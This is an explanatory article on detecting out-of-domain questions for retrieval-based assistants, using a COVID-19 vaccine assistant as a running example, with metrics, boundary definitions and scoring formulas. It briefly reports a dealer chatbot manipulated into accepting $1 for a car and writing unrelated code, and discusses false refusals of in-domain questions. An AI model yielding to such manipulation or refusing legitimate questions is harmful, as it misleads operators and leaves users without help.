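# Out-of-Distribution Detection for Question Answering: Drawing the Boundary of a Domain and Deciding When to Abstain

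## What a domain-specific assistant should decline to answer

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for question answering is the task of recognising questions outside the domain a system serves, so that the system can decline them. It matters most for domain-specific assistants, which organisations deploy for a limited subject or purpose such as vaccine advice, banking or airline bookings. Users ask these assistants some questions that the operator did not prepare for. The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Domain Detection* gives the example of a diabetes chatbot asked about an unrelated illness, and lists three possible responses: decline, redirect the user, or ask for clarification. In statistics, a "distribution" is the population that examples come from. A question is always out of distribution relative to some reference, and choosing that reference is much of the difficulty.

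### The parts of the system

*Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo et al., 2022) describes VIRA, the Vaccine Information Resource Assistant, which IBM Research and Johns Hopkins launched in July 2021 for people with doubts about COVID-19 vaccines. Medical and public-health experts wrote every answer, in 280 characters or fewer. A classifier matched each question to one of 181 supported concerns and gave the match a confidence score. If the best match scored below 0.296, VIRA sent a set reply instead of an expert answer, and it could also offer a menu of the three closest concerns.

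Many newer assistants compose their answers instead of picking them from a list, usually with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) gave this name to models that combine what a language model learned in training with text fetched from outside it. The operator assembles a knowledge base, a fixed collection of documents or expert answers. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The system then embeds each question it receives, finds the passages with the nearest embeddings, and gives them to a language model, which writes a reply from them.

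If someone asks a vaccine assistant for a soup recipe, an ordinary retriever still returns the three closest passages about vaccines, because it ranks passages without testing whether any of them is relevant enough. The language model will often write a fluent answer anyway, using those passages and whatever it learned in training.

Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a RAG system on VIRA's material and had people rate its replies from 1 to 5. Average relevance fell from 4.71 for questions inside the domain to 4.37 for questions outside it, while correctness barely changed (4.43 against 4.38). On a second knowledge base, about substance use, relevance fell further, from 3.03 to 2.31. So bad replies in these tests were usually irrelevant and only occasionally false.

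A detector scores a question or classifies it as inside or outside the domain, usually before the language model writes anything. If the detector places the question outside, the assistant abstains. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, which can take many forms, from saying "I don't know" to disputing the question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when language models abstain, gives its automatic judge similar criteria. The judge is instructed to count a reply as abstention if it points out a fault in the question, but not if it answers the question as written without a caveat.

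### Four questions for a vaccine assistant

Imagine an assistant modelled on VIRA but that uses RAG. Its operator has declared COVID-19 vaccines as its subject, and its knowledge base holds a few hundred expert answers. Four people write to it.

| Question | On the declared subject? | Can the knowledge base support an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vaccine safe while I'm breastfeeding? | Yes | Yes |
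| How cold must a pharmacy keep the Pfizer vaccine? | Yes | No |
| How do I make lentil soup? | No | No |
| What is ivermectin? | No | Yes, from one stray passage |

The assistant should answer the breastfeeding question from the passage that the experts wrote for it. Abstaining would be a false refusal, leaving a user without an answer to a question within the assistant's domain.

Retrieval will appear to succeed on the storage question because the knowledge base has passages on what the Pfizer vaccine is, who can get it and what side effects it has. All of them will rank highly, but none gives a temperature. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses the term "hard negatives" for passages that the retriever ranks highly although they lack the answer. The language model may well produce the correct temperature from its training, but the operator would then be publishing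 medical information that no expert vetted and that nothing in the knowledge base can confirm. In a good reply, the assistant says that its sources do not cover storage and refers the person to a pharmacist or the manufacturer.

The soup question also calls for abstention, but here the assistant should say that it deals only with COVID-19 vaccines. When *PassiveQA* (2026), a question-answering framework, declines a question, it tells the user whether the topic is missing from the knowledge base or the topic is there but the needed information is not. This seems worth the trouble, because someone who asks about storing a vaccine and is told "I can only discuss vaccines" would be confused, and would probably rephrase the question and try again.

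"What is Ivermectin?" is a borderline question for VIRA. Ivermectin is an antiparasitic drug that some people took for COVID-19, and the question is among the 181 concerns on VIRA's list, probably because Gretz and colleagues extended the list by watching what users asked. VIRA should decline the question if its declared subject is read strictly, since the drug is not a vaccine, but should answer if its domain includes everything in its knowledge base. Answering seems right here, because experts wrote the passage and the person may be weighing the drug against vaccination.

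Other stray content should not be trusted in the same way. Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its "mother". *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’*, an article in The Conversation, reports that the company attributed this to scripts staff had written years earlier. The likely trigger was a customer typing something that looked like a birthdate. In such a case, the operator should want the assistant to decline to answer, and should delete the script. A question like the one about ivermectin may fall inside or outside the domain, depending on which of several reasonable definitions the operator adopts.

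### Support and permission

An assistant may also have to decline a question that its knowledge base answers perfectly well. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues separate two judgements. The first is whether the fixed knowledge base can support a grounded answer, and this is what they mean by in-domain and out-of-domain. The second is whether policy permits the answer at all. Crossing the two gives four cases:

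| | Policy allows an answer | Policy restricts an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base supports an answer | Answer from the knowledge base | Refuse, through a separate policy layer |
| Knowledge base does not support an answer | Abstain or redirect | Abstain, and perhaps flag the question |

The breastfeeding question is at top left, and the storage and soup questions are at bottom left. A question about which medical condition to fake to escape an employer's vaccine mandate belongs at top right. The knowledge base has a passage on genuine medical reasons to avoid the vaccine, which provides all the material for a reply, so no measure of support will detect the problem. A request for help forging a vaccination card goes at bottom right.

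Topic is not one of the axes, and an off-topic question can fall in either row, as the soup and ivermectin questions do. An operator can prohibit all off-topic answers by policy, which moves the ivermectin question from top left to top right without any change to the knowledge base.

People also easily mistake hostile questions for ones the knowledge base can't answer. Users of the message board 4chan once flooded VIRA with questions, many of them toxic, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues first thought of these as a ready-made set of out-of-domain questions. But the knowledge base turned out to answer some of them, so the team had to label 201 by hand according to whether it could answer each one, regardless of the asker's motives.

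Wen and colleagues propose a scheme with a third element, the model's confidence. For a question *x* and a candidate reply *y*, they write *a(x)* for how answerable the question is, *c(x, y)* for the model's confidence in the reply, and *h* for how well the question and reply accord with human values. Each runs from 0 to 1. If any of them is 0, the system abstains fully; if all are 1, it answers; otherwise, the designer chooses a rule to combine them. Confidence should be scored separately because a language model can be confident and correct about a question that the assistant should still refer elsewhere, such as a question about lentil soup put to a vaccine assistant.

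### Two failures, one of them off topic

In 2023 a software engineer named Chris White asked the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, for a Python script to solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (quoted in VentureBeat). The chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, wrote one. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that the chatbot had often refused silly requests and insisted on talking about cars in the logs its reporter reviewed. A topic filter could have blocked White's request, since fluid dynamics is far from the subjects a car dealer's chatbot needs to cover.

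The same filter would not have prevented the dealer's more famous embarrassment, in which another user got the chatbot to accept $1 for a new Tahoe with a list price of $58,195, because the price of a car is on topic.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to a question within its domain. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, but the tribunal held that the airline was responsible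 for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

The tribunal noted that Air Canada had not said what kind of chatbot this was, so the ruling doesn't show whether a language model or an old script produced the sentence. Either way, the question concerned an Air Canada fare and the website held the correct rule, so a detector that judges questions, whether by topic or by support, would have rightly let it through. Only a check of the reply against the bereavement page could have caught the mistake. Errors of this type keep turning up. *It's okay to stub your toe* (Canadian Auto Dealer, 2026) recounts how the chatbot at BMW Toronto offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, which was exactly what he still owed on it.

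### Counting a detector's mistakes

Some outside questions are harder to detect than others. Near questions, such as the one about storage, are close to the domain in topic, while far questions, such as the one about soup, are remote from it. Researchers use the same terms for other kinds of data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), which studies medical records, creates near examples by splitting one dataset by sex or age, and notes that far examples are easier to detect. A detector tested only on far questions will therefore look better than it is.

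Measuring a detector requires a set of questions labeled as inside or outside the domain. Here, outside questions are the positive case. Recall is the share of outside questions that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are outside. The false-refusal rate is the share of inside questions that the detector flags, assuming the assistant abstains on every flagged question.

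Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested a detector that models each class of questions as overlapping clouds of embeddings, using 150 in-domain and 150 out-of-domain questions. It flagged 48 of the out-of-domain questions (32% recall) and 16 of the in-domain ones (a false-refusal rate of about 11%), so its precision was 48/64, or 75%. The language model GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, flagged 89 and 24, which is better recall (59%) but more false refusals (16%). Both recall figures are uncertain because the out-of-domain questions came from the 4chan collection, where the team had already found answerable ones, so a few of the apparent misses may have been correct.

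Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If only 50 of every 1,000 real users asked something outside the domain, the first detector, at the same rates, would catch 16 of those 50 and turn away about 101 of the other 950. Its precision would drop to about 14%. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a detector that never flags anything would be right 95% of the time here. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), an early paper on the subject, warns against accuracy for this reason.

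Readers who compare false positive rates across papers should check which class each paper treats as positive, because the same name can refer to different errors. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats inside examples as positive, and reports the share of outside examples the detector accepts when it correctly accepts 95% of inside ones. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) treats outside examples as positive, and reports the share of inside examples the detector wrongly flags, and might therefore refuse to answer, when it catches 95% of outside ones. Lower is better for both.

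All of these figures except AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) require a threshold, the score above which the detector classifies a question as outside the domain. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outside question scores higher than a randomly chosen inside one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The same detector scores can give different AUROCs depending on what "outside" means. Suppose a detector scores the four questions to the vaccine assistant by their distance from the centre of the knowledge base, with these invented results: breastfeeding 0.1, vaccine storage 0.2, ivermectin 0.5 and soup 0.9. If "outside" means off topic, the outside questions are ivermectin and soup. Both score higher than the other two questions, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1. If "outside" means unsupported, the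 outside questions are storage and soup. Storage scores below ivermectin, which the knowledge base can answer, so one of the four pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75.

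## Five ways to define the boundary of a domain

"Outside the domain" can mean more than off-topic or unsupported. Developers and researchers define a domain's boundary in at least five ways: by the data a model learned from, a list of supported requests, a scope written in the assistant's instructions, the contents of the knowledge base, or the set of questions that the model can answer correctly. The breastfeeding question is inside the vaccine assistant's domain under all five definitions. Many other questions are inside under some definitions and outside under others, partly because the boundaries are set by different people and change at different times.

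### The training distribution

Most research on OOD detection defines the domain by the model's training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the task as detecting test examples that come from a different distribution than the training data, and adds that the application should determine what "distribution" means. For most tasks, the survey takes it to mean the labels, so a photo of a frog is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

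The model's developer, often a different company from the assistant's operator, sets this boundary by choosing the training data. That data is only a sample, so it does not show exactly where the distribution behind it ends, which can leave it unclear whether a question is inside. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by brightening a set of test photos in steps. One classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but nothing marks the step at which the photos left the distribution. The researchers conclude that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously inside.

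Language models make the problem worse because their training text covers so much of the web that the boundary has become blurry, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. If the training data is public, outsiders can sometimes check for overlap. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that read both images and text, estimates that for at least 90% of open models, at most 5% of one of its collections of unusual images overlaps with the training data. It needs a separate argument for closed models.

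Even a clear boundary would not guarantee a good detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector using distances between the network's internal features reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. They argue more broadly that having unusual features or producing an uncertain prediction is not the same as being outside the training distribution.

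The training data stays fixed once training ends, but the world keeps changing. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. When the developer releases a new model, the boundary changes suddenly, and the operator may have no way to find out where it now lies.

The training distribution works best as a boundary when the training data and the intended domain coincide. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) describe Mini-Enedina, a small language model trained only on one engineering problem, the analysis of beams under load. A soup recipe is outside both its training data and its intended domain. Even so, the researchers write that getting such a model to decline questions outside its domain takes deliberate engineering. For a vaccine assistant built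 on a general language model, soup recipes are well inside the training distribution, so this boundary would exclude almost nothing.

### A list of supported requests

The operator can instead list the requests that the assistant handles and treat everything else as outside the domain. VIRA's 181 concerns are such a list. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers.

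A boundary defined by a list is easy to audit because anyone can check a question against the entries. But each entry covers many wordings, so someone still has to decide whether a question matches. The list changes only when somebody edits it.

Software that sorts questions into categories may also assign questions that belong to none of them to the closest one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested language models on scanned documents that belonged to none of sixteen categories, and allowed the models to reject them. Depending on the prompt, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3.1% and 20.1% of these documents and assigned most of the rest to one of the sixteen categories. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B, rejected between 37.2% and 64.2%. The paper did not measure how often the models rejected documents that did belong, so the higher rates may partly reflect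 a greater tendency to reject any document.

### A scope written in the system prompt

A system prompt is the text an operator gives a language model before any user writes to it. The operator can set the domain's boundary there with a line such as "Answer only questions about COVID-19 vaccines," and can change it in a minute without retraining anything.

When a domain is defined by a written description, whether a question falls inside it depends on how a person or a language model interprets that description. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark of off-topic requests, uses a short description of a domain to sort questions into three groups: inside, related but outside, and unrelated. In one of its worked examples, the description is "Pediatric nutrition guidance (children only)", and a question about diagnosing diabetes in adults is classed as related but outside.

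A written scope can record what the operator wants, including preferences that can't be inferred from documents or training examples. But later developments can make its wording ambiguous. An operator who wrote "COVID-19 vaccines" in 2021 probably didn't consider a combined vaccine against flu and COVID-19, and it is unclear from the phrase whether questions about the flu component are in scope.

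### The contents of the knowledge base

Under this definition, a question is inside the domain if a reader could derive its answer from one or more passages in the knowledge base. The people who write and select the documents therefore set the boundary, often without realizing it. Adding or deleting a document can move the boundary immediately.

Some questions need a little inference. A passage that recommends a vaccine for everyone over 12 answers a parent who asks about a 15-year-old. It doesn't really answer a vegan who asks whether the vaccine is suitable, and who probably wants to know about animal ingredients. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates conversations for testing language models as judges, includes questions that are near the edge of what the source covers but that a careful reader can still answer. It counts refusing an answerable question as a flaw.

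### What the model can answer correctly

Guérin and colleagues argue that a detector's real job is to stop wrong outputs. For a model *f*, they define its scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

*D*<sub>f</sub> = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Here Ω(*x*) is the true answer for input *x*. Anything else is "out of model scope". For a RAG assistant, *f* is best understood as the whole system, including the retriever and the knowledge base.

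This boundary results from the training, the documents and the retriever, and it moves whenever any of them changes. Telling whether a question falls inside it requires the correct answer, which the assistant doesn't have when a user asks. The operator therefore has to estimate the boundary from test questions with known answers.

The argument for this definition is that the training distribution is only a proxy for it, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin and colleagues ran tests with 27 sets of unfamiliar or altered images and two network designs. They warn that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that the detector with the best OOD results is not reliably the best at catching errors.

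This argument is strong for an image classifier, whose operator usually wants every correct label it can get, but weaker for a domain-specific assistant. The operator of a vaccine assistant doesn't want it to give out recipes for lentil soup, even correct ones. Many questions, such as "Should I get the vaccine if I'm nervous?", also have no single correct answer to compare the assistant's answer with.

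Terminology also varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that don't produce the internal features the model's predictions depend on. An input could be out of scope in this sense even if the model's prediction is correct by luck.

### Six questions that divide the definitions

Suppose the operator of the imagined vaccine assistant keeps a list of supported concerns alongside the knowledge base and reads the written scope, "COVID-19 vaccines", strictly. Below, "training data" means the text the general language model learned from, and "answered correctly" means answered correctly by the whole assistant, including retrieval.

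| Question | Training data | Supported list | Written scope | Knowledge base | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How cold must a pharmacy keep the Pfizer vaccine? | In | Out | In | Out | In |
| How do I make lentil soup? | In | Out | Out | Out | In |
| What is ivermectin? | In | In | Out | In | In |
| How many doses do I need? | In | In | In | In | Out |
| Can my toddler have this autumn's updated vaccine? | Out | Out | In | In | In |
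| Does the pharmacy on Main Street have the vaccine today? | In | In | In | Out | Out |

The entries for the last three questions depend on these assumptions. The experts wrote the passage on doses in 2021, the official advice has since changed, and the assistant repeats the old advice. The experts added a passage on the autumn vaccine last week, but nobody has updated the list, and the language model finished training before the vaccine came out. This question is arguably still inside the training distribution, since the model must have seen similar questions about earlier vaccines. The pharmacy question matches a listed concern, "Where can I get vaccinated?", but the expert answer gives only general directions and doesn't cover today's stock.

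Any two definitions give different answers to at least two of these questions. The list and the knowledge base differ on only two, which makes sense because experts often write one answer for each listed concern. The two stop matching when someone updates one and forgets to update the other.

The knowledge base is the best single guide to whether the assistant should answer these six questions. With it, the assistant would answer the questions about ivermectin and the autumn vaccine and abstain on those about storage, soup and the pharmacy's stock, which all seems right. It fails on the number of doses, where the passage needs correcting. The six questions were chosen to make the definitions disagree, so they don't show how often each definition would fail with real users.

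### Query-knowledge relevance

"Enough information to answer" is still informal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, give a formal alternative that measures how much the documents improve the answer. For a question *q* and a knowledge base *D*, in slightly simplified notation:

*r*(*q*|*D*) = sup<sub>θ∈Θ</sub> { sup<sub>S⊆D</sub> *P*<sub>θ</sub>(correct | *q*, *S*) − *P*<sub>θ</sub>(correct | *q*) }

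Here θ is a generator, a language model that writes answers, and Θ is the set of generators under consideration. *S* is any selection of passages from the knowledge base. "Sup", short for supremum, can be read as "the best achievable value". Each generator's gain is its chance of answering correctly with the most helpful passages minus its chance without any. The relevance *r* is the largest gain over all generators. A question is "in-knowledge" if *r* is above zero and "out-of-knowledge" otherwise.

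The outer supremum matters because a documented fact may bring no gain to a particular generator. Suppose the knowledge base explains that the vaccine cannot change a person's DNA. These are invented probabilities of a correct answer from two generators:

| Question | Generator | Without passages | With the best passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the vaccine change my DNA? | Strong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
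| Can the vaccine change my DNA? | Weak | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| How cold must a pharmacy keep the Pfizer vaccine? | Strong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| How cold must a pharmacy keep the Pfizer vaccine? | Weak | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If the strong generator were the only one, the DNA question would have zero relevance and count as outside, even though a passage was written to answer it. A better language model would therefore make the knowledge base appear to cover less. Zero relevance might help decide whether retrieval is worthwhile, but it is a poor reason to refuse a question. Once Θ includes the weak generator, *r* is at least 0.28, and the question is inside. It would be outside again if every generator in Θ could already answer it perfectly without the passage.

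Taking the supremum can also put too many questions inside the domain. The weak generator does slightly better on the storage question because a passage mentions that the vaccine travels frozen, which helps it guess the temperature. That gain puts the question inside the domain, although no passage gives the temperature. At the extreme, Θ could contain a generator that answers correctly whenever it receives a passage, however irrelevant, and incorrectly otherwise. Every question would then have a relevance of 1. The definition therefore needs a sensible choice of Θ, and probably a threshold above zero.

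It also treats outdated documents differently from the table of six questions. If the only passage on doses gives the old number, it cannot raise the chance of a correct answer, so *r* is zero and the question is outside the domain. To be relevant in this sense, a passage must support an answer, and that answer must be true. Retrieval errors do not count, because the inner supremum is calculated as if the best passages had already been found.

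Nobody can compute *r* in general, because even a knowledge base of 300 passages has 2<sup>300</sup> possible selections, not counting the answers a generator might write. Li and colleagues therefore estimate relevance indirectly, with a statistical test that compares a new question with questions known to be answerable.

### Why topic gives no sharp line

A domain can be defined by what its questions are about, but subjects nest and overlap. COVID-19 vaccines belong to vaccination, which belongs to medicine, and "Can my employer make me get vaccinated?" is about both vaccines and employment law.

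People disagree about topic even when they have a fixed set of categories. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had twelve annotators label about 9,100 English sentences, with three annotators for each sentence. They chose topics from the Dewey Decimal Classification, which libraries use to arrange books. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.52 with ten broad topics and 0.42 with a hundred narrower ones. When annotators saw five sentences at a time, agreement stayed at 0.52 for the broad topics and fell to 0.38 for the narrower ones. Much of the agreement on single sentences came from annotators labelling them as having no identifiable topic.

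Deciding whether a question is about vaccines should be easier than choosing among a hundred subjects, so agreement about which questions belong in an assistant's domain could be higher. But users also write short messages, such as "Is it safe?", whose topic the assistant can't identify without the earlier conversation.

Some domains have no single central subject. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues explain that helping people with substance use draws on clinical treatment, mental health expertise and peer support. Their knowledge base of 629 question-answer pairs covers legal and illegal drugs, mental health, treatment and recovery, with material from several health agencies and the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Someone who asks how to sleep without drinking is asking about both insomnia and alcohol. An assistant that treated sleep as off topic and sent this person to a sleep clinic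 would fail to give the help the service is meant to provide.

### Unfamiliar style and unfamiliar subject

A question can also look out-of-domain because of its writing style. The question "yo is da jab gonna mess me up" looks nothing like an expert's FAQ, but it is an ordinary question about side effects.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, by Arora, Huang and He, offers a way to separate the two kinds of difference. They assume that the features of a text *x* divide into semantic features *s*, which help to determine its label *y*, and background features *b*, which do not:

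*p*(*x*) = *p*(*s*) *p*(*b*), with *p*(*b*|*y*) = *p*(*b*) and *p*(*s*|*y*) ≠ *p*(*s*)

A semantic shift changes *s*, as when a request belongs to a class the model never learned. A background shift changes *b*, as between film reviews and book reviews, which use similar words for praise but differ in much of their other vocabulary.

The type of shift affects which detector works. For a classifier, *p*(*y*|*x*) is proportional to *p*(*s*|*y*) *p*(*y*), so the background doesn't affect the prediction. A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence should therefore miss background shifts. A detector that estimates *p*(*x*), the probability of the text, responds to both types of shift.

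Experiments largely supported this. Arora, Huang and He trained on film reviews and treated Yelp reviews of businesses as outside the domain. Their text-probability detector reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.575 for classifier confidence. When they trained on five categories of news and treated 36 others as outside the domain, classifier confidence did better, with 0.789 against 0.602 for text probability.

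The film-review classifier was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on the Yelp reviews. The text-probability detector was therefore almost perfect at flagging texts that the classifier could handle just as well as film reviews. A vaccine assistant with this kind of detector might refuse to answer people because they use slang or dialect. The paper also warns that malicious actors could use such detectors to discriminate against demographic groups.

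Background features can include subject as well as style. Film and restaurant reviews have different subjects, but subject is background when the task is to tell praise from criticism. In question answering, the correct answer can serve as the label. Replacing "the vaccine" with "da jab" doesn't change the correct answer, so that difference is background, but replacing "my 40-year-old husband" with "my 4-year-old son" may well change it, so age is semantic. Arora, Huang and He acknowledge that separating background from semantic features so cleanly is a simplification.

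### Can the operator simply stipulate the scope?

Whoever runs an assistant can declare what it covers, which partly resolves these problems. If the operator of the vaccine assistant excludes ivermectin, no measurement of topic or distance can show that the decision is mistaken, though it might still be unwise. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, defines OOD data by reference to an "application domain". Developers following it should consult the documented boundary of that domain and analyse which inputs outside it could cause serious harm.

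Under stipulation, the operator decides where the boundary is, but still has to describe it in words that have borderline cases. "Children only" excludes a question about adults with diabetes, but it leaves unclear whether the nutrition assistant should advise a 17-year-old, or a pregnant woman who asks what to eat for her baby.

The operator can make the wording more precise, for instance by setting an age limit. But a more precise boundary can fit the assistant's purpose less well. The rule "Answer every question that contains the word *vaccine*, and no others" is almost perfectly precise, but it would admit a request for a poem about vaccines and exclude "Is the jab safe?"

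Even a detailed list of subjects leaves gaps. The *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) serves scientists who deposit structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Before retrieval, a language model checks each message against lists of permitted and excluded subjects. It accepts questions about subjects such as deposition, validation reports, data formats and structural biology methods, and declines sales pitches, job applications and spam. A question about which drugs bind to a certain protein fits neither list. A question about how X-ray crystallography works is permitted as a structural biology method, but the documentation may not explain it. The help desk therefore also instructs the answering model to say when the retrieved passages are insufficient.

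Researchers can also change the boundary by accident when they reword it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues define the domain by what the knowledge base can answer, but the prompts they tried for GPT-4o describe it in several ways. One uses that definition, another also requires the question to match the knowledge base in style and intent, and a third excludes questions about future events. "Will I need a booster every year?" could be inside the domain under the first prompt, if a passage discusses the issue, and outside it under the third. When such prompts produce different scores, the reason may be that they describe different domains, rather than that one improves the model's judgement.

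Little has been published on how to word a scope. The closest work is *Botender* (2025), a system that helps online communities design bots together. It uses language models to find phrases in a bot's instructions that are too vague, or so specific that they hinder the bot's broader goal. It then generates test messages that expose the problem, so the community can discuss a concrete case.

The vaccine assistant's operator could do the same with "Answer only questions about COVID-19 vaccines." If the broader goal is to help hesitant people decide whether to get vaccinated, that instruction is too narrow. "What is ivermectin?" and "Should I wear a mask after my second dose?" are good test messages. The operator can rule on each and add the rulings to the prompt as examples. New borderline questions will keep arriving, and for some of them either ruling would be reasonable. If a detector's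 decision differs from the operator's on one of those, that is a different kind of mistake from accepting a clearly unrelated request, such as one for soup.

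## Measuring how far a question lies from the knowledge base

Once an operator has decided what the assistant covers, software has to determine which incoming questions fall within that scope. A popular shortcut is to measure how closely each question resembles the knowledge base and abstain when the resemblance is weak. This takes little extra computation in a RAG system, because the retriever already compares every question with the passages.

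Measuring how far a question lies from the knowledge base is worthwhile because irrelevant passages can make answers less accurate. Li and colleagues (2024), who defined query-knowledge relevance, had GPT-3.5 answer biomedical research questions with and without passages from a collection of medical textbooks. Its accuracy was 48.6% without the passages and 22.9% with them. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 29.0%.

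### From a question to a verdict

The detector converts the question *q* into an embedding and computes its similarity *S*(*q*, *d*) to each passage *d* in the knowledge base. A common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question and passage embeddings, which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The detector then uses these similarities to compute a score *t*(*q*), which is higher for questions farther from the knowledge base. If the score reaches a threshold *c*, the detector flags the question as outside the domain.

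The simplest score uses only the passage most similar to the question:

*t*<sub>max</sub>(*q*) = −max<sub>d∈D</sub> *S*(*q*, *d*)

The minus sign turns similarity into foreignness. Another option is to use the *k*-th most similar passage, so that one lucky match can't make a question look familiar. If *s*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *s*<sub>2</sub> ≥ … are the similarities in descending order, this score is

*t*<sub>kth</sub>(*q*) = −*s*<sub>k</sub>

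The energy score, adapted from work on classifiers, combines the *k* most similar passages:

*t*<sub>energy</sub>(*q*) = −τ log( exp(*s*<sub>1</sub>/τ) + … + exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>/τ) )

The temperature τ controls how much the closest passages dominate the energy score. When τ is very small, the score is almost the same as the maximum-similarity score. When τ is large, it is approximately the negative of the average similarity, plus a constant that is the same for every question.

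Here are the three scores for questions to the vaccine assistant, using invented similarities, *k* = 3 and τ = 1:

| Question | Three highest similarities | Maximum similarity | Third neighbour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the vaccine safe while I'm breastfeeding? | 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 | −0.85 | −0.55 | −1.774 |
| How cold must a pharmacy keep the Pfizer vaccine? | 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −1.779 |
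| How do I make lentil soup? | 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −1.282 |

All three scores rank the soup question as the least familiar by a wide margin, but they rank the other two differently. Maximum similarity ranks the breastfeeding question as the most familiar because one passage was written for it, though the few others near it are only loosely related. The other two scores rank the storage question as more familiar than the breastfeeding question because several passages are about the Pfizer vaccine, though none answers the question. Maximum similarity has the opposite weakness, since a single stray passage is enough to make a question look familiar. This is useful when the passage is about ivermectin, but misleading when it is a leftover script about a chatbot's mother.

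Mahalanobis distance measures how far a question lies from a whole cloud of embeddings instead of from individual passages. If *e* is the question's embedding, μ is the centre of the cloud and *C* is its covariance matrix, which records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction, the squared distance is

*t*<sub>Maha</sub>(*q*) = (*e* − μ) *C*<sup>−1</sup> (*e* − μ)<sup>T</sup>

Suppose embeddings had two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A question 3 units from the centre along the first direction scores (3/3)² = 1. A question 1 unit away along the second scores (1/0.5)² = 4, so it counts as farther from the domain. This makes sense if people ask the assistant about many different side effects but almost always about a vaccine, because a small step away from vaccines is then more unusual than a new side effect. The cloud can consist of passages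 or of known inside questions. When the inside questions form several classes, the detector can measure the distance to each class and keep the smallest.

### Turning a score into a p-value

A score of −0.70 means little by itself, since a different embedding model might give the same question −0.40. Li and colleagues therefore compare each new score with the scores of reference questions that the knowledge base can answer. This is a goodness-of-fit test whose null hypothesis is that the new question comes from the same distribution as the reference questions.

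For a reference set *Q*, they estimate the share of answerable questions that score no higher than the new one:

*F̂*(*t*(*q*)) = (1 + number of *q*<sub>i</sub> in *Q* with *t*(*q*<sub>i</sub>) ≤ *t*(*q*)) / (1 + |*Q*|)

The p-value is 1 − *F̂*. Suppose 97 of 99 reference questions score no higher than the new question. Then *F̂* = (1 + 97)/(1 + 99) = 0.98, and p = 0.02. At a significance level of 5%, the detector flags the question.

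A p-value of 0.02 means that only about 2% of answerable questions would look this foreign, not that the question has a 2% chance of being inside the domain. A large p-value does not show that the knowledge base supports an answer, since the storage question could easily score like a typical reference question.

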